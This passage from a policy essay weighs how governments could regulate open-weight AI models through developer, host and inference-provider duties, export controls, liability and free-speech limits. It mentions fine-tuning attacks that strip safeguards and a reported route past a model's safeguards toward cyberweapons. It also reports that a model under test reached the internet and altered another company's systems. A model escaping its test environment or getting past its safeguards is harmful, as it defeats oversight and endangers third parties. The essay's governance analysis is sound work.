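The developer could then keep the next model hosted for longer or filter dangerous material out of its training data. It would need to check that the filtering worked, because Casper and colleagues report that a filtering method OpenAI's researchers tried on gpt-oss was ineffective.

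Some people want governments to ban open-weight models because nobody can recall them. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that a US ban would leave the field to Chinese models, which nobody can recall either. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for safety and performance, and pay only on delivery.

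Criminals would still have the older models under such a fund. But if the new models were good enough, most lawful users would switch to them, and platforms could then remove a dangerous older model without disrupting many people's work. Before paying, the government would have to test whether people could strip out the safeguards.

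## Choosing which legal duties to place on whom

Governments can regulate open weights without banning them, for example by requiring developers to test models, hosting platforms to keep upload records, or inference providers to check their customers. Most AI laws so far apply to developers, who know a lot about a model before release but very little about how it is used afterwards.

### What the EU asks of developers

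The EU's AI Act has regulated general-purpose models since August 2025. Every developer must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. A developer is exempt from these last three duties if it publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence.

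Many open-weight models don't meet this definition. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or makes large users ask for separate permission. Developers may still forbid particular dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate to the risk. Inkling's Apache 2.0 licence should qualify, but Kimi K3's probably wouldn't, because larger hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

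The exemption makes little difference to monitoring, because the Act doesn't require developers of ordinary general-purpose models to look for misuse. That duty applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can add smaller models, and a developer can argue that a larger one poses no such risk. Open models in this class lose the exemption, and their developers must test them, reduce the risks, and track and report serious incidents. Inkling would cross the threshold at about 41 trillion tokens of training text, by the formula given earlier. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, so models of Inkling's size could fall on either side of the threshold.

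The EU Code of Practice describes how developers of systemic-risk models can meet these duties. Signatories agree to keep checking after release whether the risks are still acceptable. Some suggested methods don't require observing users. These include bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, and searches of software repositories, public forums and known malware. Logging requests works only for hosted models, but a developer that uses its own open model in a product must monitor that product.

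These terms are realistic for open weights, but a developer could search one forum twice a year and claim to have met them. Regulators could test the searches against known cases. For example, 10a Labs found 411 malicious applications on GitHub, and regulators could ask each developer which of the ones built on its models it already knew about. They would also need to examine companies that haven't signed the code, such as Meta, which refused to sign in July 2025 but still has to comply with the Act.

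### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU calls the company legally responsible for a model its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

A new provider's duties mostly concern its own changes, unless the model poses systemic risk. Cursor would easily qualify as a new provider for Composer 2. Lee Robinson estimates that Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as training the base model did, which is about nine times the threshold of one third.

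Most people who remove a model's safeguards would fall far below a threshold based on computing. If a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens and someone fine-tuned it on 300 million, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks on filtered models, the fine-tuning would take about 0.003 percent as much computing as the original training. The amount of computing used to change a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. A better rule would require anyone who publishes a modified model to name the original model and state whether the changes weaken its safeguards, however little computing they took.

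### What the EU can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have an extra year to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. This extension covers DeepSeek R1 but not gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the cut-off.

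The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. With open weights, the developer could comply by deleting its download page, but every existing copy would keep working.

Hosting platforms come under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Services that store users' files have no general duty to monitor them, but must act on reports of illegal content and tell the police when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty to tell the police is the nearest EU equivalent to a suspicious-order report for AI, though it covers only such crimes. It is less clear whether this duty applies to an inference provider that deletes each request after answering it.

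### Which developers the state laws cover

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers above it whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

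California makes no exception for open weights. Google, Meta and OpenAI all have enough revenue to face the stricter duties, so those duties cover an open model from any of them if its training used enough computing power. But revenue is a poor guide to how widely people use an open model, because a laboratory can give away its weights, earn almost nothing from them, and have millions of people using the model on other companies' machines.

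All three laws cover only developers, not companies that just store or run someone else's model. The Illinois audits could still help with open weights if auditors check whether a developer tested altered versions of its model before release, because the developer can't correct a missed danger afterwards.

### What followed the US recommendation to monitor

In its 2024 review, NTIA considered whether the US government should restrict, monitor or promote open weights, and recommended monitoring. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at the time but wanted the government to keep the option of restricting future models.

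The monitoring NTIA had in mind would cover the whole field, using test results and other information from developers, platforms and independent auditors. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warned that such monitoring could burden small companies and expose trade secrets, and that a badly run programme could waste public money without reducing risk much. It also noted that people make sexual deepfakes and child abuse images with models far too small to count as "dual-use foundation models", so restrictions on that class would not cover those models.

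The US government then moved in several directions:

| Date | What the US government did | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Required export licences for closed weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | None, because the rule left them out |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would rescind that rule | None |
| 2 June 2026 | Issued an executive order that bars mandatory licensing or preclearance of models | Protects their release |
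| 12 June 2026 | Ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two closed models | None directly |
| August 2026 | Set up a voluntary review of closed models | Doesn't restrict open models once they are released |

The first two entries come from Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* and ThinkSet. The terms of the executive order come from K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026).

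The White House does not plan to publish the August framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) concludes that the framework apparently excludes open models. MacCarthy points to Meta, which offers Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model and plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. During a security test, a tester's mistake let version 1.1 reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta's plan to publish the weights of version 1.2 does not justify testing that version less.

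This criticism is valid for testing before release, when Meta can still fix or withhold the model. The government has also done part of what NTIA recommended, since US and British officials tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities in July 2026. But tests can't show how people use a model. That information would have to come from platforms and inference providers, and a review of closed models before release won't collect it.

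### China's guidance and its plans for weight exports

China published its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is guidance from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, not a law, and has no penalties of its own. The 2025 version was the first authoritative Chinese government discussion of the risks of open weights, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). One of those risks was that a defect in an open model could spread to everything built on it.

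TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has separate guidelines for model developers, application builders, operators and users. The American state laws don't divide responsibility this way. Companies should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun, of a government-backed research academy, told CCTV that the approach combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of China's internet regulator, acknowledged that China still doesn't have enough routine testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, or to measure how strong safeguards are.

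China may also restrict exports of weights. In July 2026, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had discussed limits on both closed and open models with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) predicts a three-tier system in which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

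Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against control. The government could stop a release, but it allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a crackdown, since people in China already have to verify their identity to reach a large audience online. A growing risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests seems a likelier cause. Leaders of Chinese laboratories said in the summer of 2026 that they had felt no pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

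Foreigners could still use the models remotely under the reported plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is considering export controls on AI technologies*. Developers could then monitor foreign use of new models again, but Chinese companies would hold the records. A foreign hospital using these models could no longer keep its data at home, and police investigating a fraud would need cooperation from China.

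### What the order to Anthropic showed about nationality

The US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't verify nationality, even for customers with accounts on its own service.

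The R Street Institute explains why. People signed up with an email address, and the company didn't ask for their nationality. An IP address gives a rough location, which a user can disguise with a virtual private network, and location doesn't establish citizenship. An American could also pass the model's answers to a foreigner.

Anthropic could have demanded passports, given enough time, so R Street goes too far in calling compliance "completely impossible". But if Anthropic had checked 100 million people and 1 percent of the cases had needed five minutes of review by staff, the reviews would have taken about 83,000 hours. Passports also don't settle every case, because US export law normally treats permanent residents like citizens. No identity check would have stopped people from forwarding answers.

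The legal basis was uncertain too. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably relied on a rule that treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as receiving an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many of its members thought existing law didn't cover it. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

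*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. The two sides still disagreed about how serious the original problem was. The government's side described a way past the model's safeguards that could help build a cyberweapon, while Anthropic said a tester had found only minor flaws that other public models could find too.

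Checking nationality would work even less well for open weights. A platform could ask for a passport at the first download, but it couldn't check people who later got copies elsewhere. Checking a passport also wouldn't show whether its holder intends to commit fraud. Adding safeguards, the remedy that ended the dispute, wouldn't be possible either, because the developer can't change copies that other people hold.

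### Making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models

In 2025, the White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who did not want to stifle innovation blocked the idea, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), but Kimi K3's release revived interest. The administration had also considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would effectively cut off US access without a licence. It had not done so by October 2026, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

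Liability can give a company a reason to take care when its customers can't judge the risk. A bank that rents a model can't easily tell whether the host has secured its servers or tested the model for hidden instructions. The host can do both and pass the cost on to customers.

A host can't guarantee that a model with trillions of weights contains no hidden backdoor, because nobody can reliably prove it. If hosts had to pay for every failure, however careful they had been, many would stop offering the models. If a small provider makes a profit of $10 on each customer, one successful claim for $1 million would wipe out the profit from 100,000 customers.

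The proposal also deals mainly with the safety of the host's own customers. It wouldn't necessarily make a host responsible when a customer uses K3 to attack someone else. And a fraudster could switch to an American or French model that the rule doesn't cover.

A narrower law could hold hosts of any open model responsible for failing to take specific steps, such as screening for a short list of serious harms, keeping flagged requests and answering reports from victims. A host that took those steps would have a defence if a customer still caused harm. Hosts would have a clear standard to meet, and the law would apply to the model a criminal uses, wherever it was made.

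### Export controls aimed at intermediaries

Export controls on published weights would be hard to enforce and may have little legal basis, because US export rules generally exempt information already public. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* adds that open weights have so far not been subject to licensing because nobody can contain their spread once they are published. Khawam argues that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints", meaning points in the supply chain that a determined user can't easily avoid.

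Data centres are one such point. Besides the customer checks described earlier, the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, the department sees a higher risk of diversion there. Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and visit the building, but they can't do any of this with a weight file.

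MacCarthy would extend controls to the companies that distribute and run models. If a model failed a safety assessment, the government could order US platforms to stop offering it and US cloud companies to stop running it. Attackers could look for the model elsewhere, but MacCarthy expects a ban to push it underground, and ordinary companies wouldn't want to use it then.

A ban on hosting a model would work better for larger models. Few people own enough chips to run Kimi K3, so a ban on hosting it would stop most people in the United States from using it. The same ban would hardly affect a model that runs on a laptop, because people could download a copy from a file-sharing site and run it themselves. Governments should reserve such bans for very large models with a dangerous ability that smaller ones lack, and review them when smaller models gain that ability.

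Export controls also don't cover domestic misuse, such as an American making deepfakes of a classmate. Just Security raises this objection and also argues that customer checks would destroy the core of open access. Ordinary duties on hosts would cover domestic and foreign customers without anyone having to establish their nationality.

### Whether publishing weights is free speech

Several groups told NTIA that the First Amendment protects publishing weights, much as some courts have found it protects source code. In 1999, a US appeals panel ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish encryption code that export rules restricted. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding precedent. The Abundance Institute argued that weights communicate information to a computer, as compiled software does.

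One argument against treating weights as protected speech is that programmers can read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read a file of a trillion numbers that way. Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

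*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) offers a model for those protections. The Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films because it lacked safeguards against censorship. The Court required a censor to decide within a short fixed time, go to court promptly to defend a ban, and prove that the film was not protected by the First Amendment. A law on model weights could require the same of the government, with secret evidence going to a judge where necessary. The order to Anthropic, which came without a public explanation of its legal basis, would not have met that standard.

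Congress has acted cautiously partly because of legal doubts. Sharma notes that a download ban may be unlawful and that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing, such as the order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems. Requiring an inference provider to keep records of its commercial service should raise fewer free-speech problems than stopping someone from publishing a file. However, inspecting users' requests raises privacy problems.

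### Competition and the industry letter

Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 230 other companies and organisations in a letter warning the US government against broad restrictions on open models. Many American companies use Chinese open models because they are cheap and nearly as good as the best closed ones. Without these open models, customers would have fewer alternatives to OpenAI and Anthropic, and those two companies could charge more.

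The signatories have a commercial interest in open models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out computing power. Their opponents have interests too, and a source told Axios that leading closed laboratories or their allies approach the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. These competing interests are a reason to prefer duties whose cost and effect an outsider can check, though they don't show which side is right.

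MacCarthy agrees with the letter that a general ban would be a terrible idea but doesn't accept that open models should therefore be exempt from safety rules. That position is reasonable if small companies can afford to comply. A start-up with 50 customers can't spread the cost of a misuse team the way a large cloud company with millions can. Exempting small hosts would save them money but show attackers which hosts to use. Governments could instead give every host the same short list of duties and fund free screening software for small ones.

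Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that the government abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims and pay more attention to the companies that provide access to models. Focusing on these companies makes sense for misuse they can see, but it is less helpful for models that people run at home, because no company provides access after the download.

### When another country publishes the model anyway

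If the United States restricted its own open models, developers elsewhere could still publish theirs. According to another Just Security article, such restrictions would probably not slow China down and would lead universities, start-ups and governments around the world to build on Chinese models instead. American police and researchers might then know less about the models that criminals use, because the developers would be abroad.

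The argument is strong against a unilateral ban on publication but much weaker against duties on companies that serve American customers, because those duties would apply to Chinese, French and American models alike. MacCarthy would also make safety compliance a condition of access to the US market, which would give foreign developers a reason to cooperate. That could work for Moonshot, which wants revenue from American cloud companies, but not for a developer that doesn't sell in the US.

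China and the United States could start with a narrow agreement in which each names an office that takes urgent warnings about models at any hour and promises to answer within a day. If American investigators found a dangerous derivative on ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting platform, they could alert the Chinese office, and Chinese investigators could alert the American office about one on Hugging Face. The offices could practise with harmless test files before an emergency.

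### Two US chemical programmes that failed in law

A duty can also disappear when its legal authority expires. From 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which required sites to report if they held more than set amounts of any of about 300 dangerous chemicals. The department ranked the sites by risk, inspected security at the most dangerous ones (about 3,200 by 2023), and checked the names of people with access against a terrorist watchlist.

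Congress had given the programme an expiry date. In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority lapsed on 28 July. Two years later, Congress still had not revived it. The sites still had their chemicals, but the department could no longer require them to report or admit inspectors, and could only advise sites that wanted its help. It also stopped vetting names, which it had been doing at a rate of about 9,000 a month.

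Even when it was in force, the programme depended on sites reporting themselves. A fertiliser business in West, Texas, told state officials that it held 270 tons of ammonium nitrate but did not tell the department, which didn't know the site existed. In April 2013, a fire there set off an explosion that killed 15 people. AI laws with computing thresholds have the same weakness, because regulators mostly rely on developers to report how much computing they used. Regulators could check those figures against cloud bills or a model's published size and training data.

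The second programme, a register of buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate, never began. In 1995, bombers used about two tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser in an attack in Oklahoma City that killed 168 people. In December 2007, Congress passed a law requiring buyers and sellers to register with the Department of Homeland Security, which would check them for links to terrorism. Sellers would also have to keep records for two years and report thefts. Congress gave the department a year to write the final rule. The department published a draft in August 2011, and in 2019 it was still releasing research on which mixtures could explode, but it never issued a final rule.

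The US proposal to make cloud companies identify foreign customers has remained a proposal since 2024, and it too may never become a binding rule. Congress can reduce this risk by writing the basic duty into law and leaving only the details to an agency. It can also set a default that applies if the agency misses its deadline. A 1984 law on hazardous waste did this by banning some wastes from landfill unless the Environmental Protection Agency finished its rules in time.

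An expiry date makes more sense for legal duties on AI than for those on fertiliser, because a duty designed for today's models may be useless in five years. But lawmakers can require a review without letting the duties lapse if they fail to agree. The existing duties could stay in force until Congress votes to change them, and companies could be required to keep any flagged records in the meantime.

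### Duties that match what each party knows

The most practical duties require a party to provide only information it already has or can easily collect. They also need a test of compliance that doesn't rely on the party's own account.

| Party | Suitable duty | What it can know | How to check compliance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test altered versions before release; search public sources for misuse afterwards | The model's abilities, public derivatives and outside reports | Repeat some of the tests; ask about misuse cases already known to the regulator | Slower releases, especially at small laboratories |
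| Person or company that publishes a modified model | Name the parent and declare any weakening of safeguards | Its own changes | Compare the weights with the parent's and test the refusals | Paperwork for hobbyists |
| Hosting platform | Keep upload records, answer reports and look for copies of removed models | Uploaders, files and download counts | Have a tester look for removed models from a new account | Wrongful removal of lawful models |
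| Inference provider | Screen for a few serious harms, keep flagged requests and report confirmed cases | Accounts, payments and requests | Send harmless test requests from invented businesses | Less privacy, and false accusations |
| Cloud company that rents out machines | Verify customers and preserve records when a court orders it | Identity, payment, hardware and hours | Try to rent a machine with false details | Less anonymity for lawful customers |
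| Application company | Take complaints and pass serious ones to the inference provider | Its own users and what they ask | Submit test complaints and time the response | Staff time at small companies |
| Public body that receives reports | Assign each report to a named person by a deadline | Patterns across many companies | Submit invented cases, including at night | Public money, and a large store of sensitive accusations |
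| Person who runs a model at home | Obey ordinary criminal law, with no duty to monitor | Everything on the machine | Investigate only with evidence of a crime | Some misuse stays hidden until someone is harmed |
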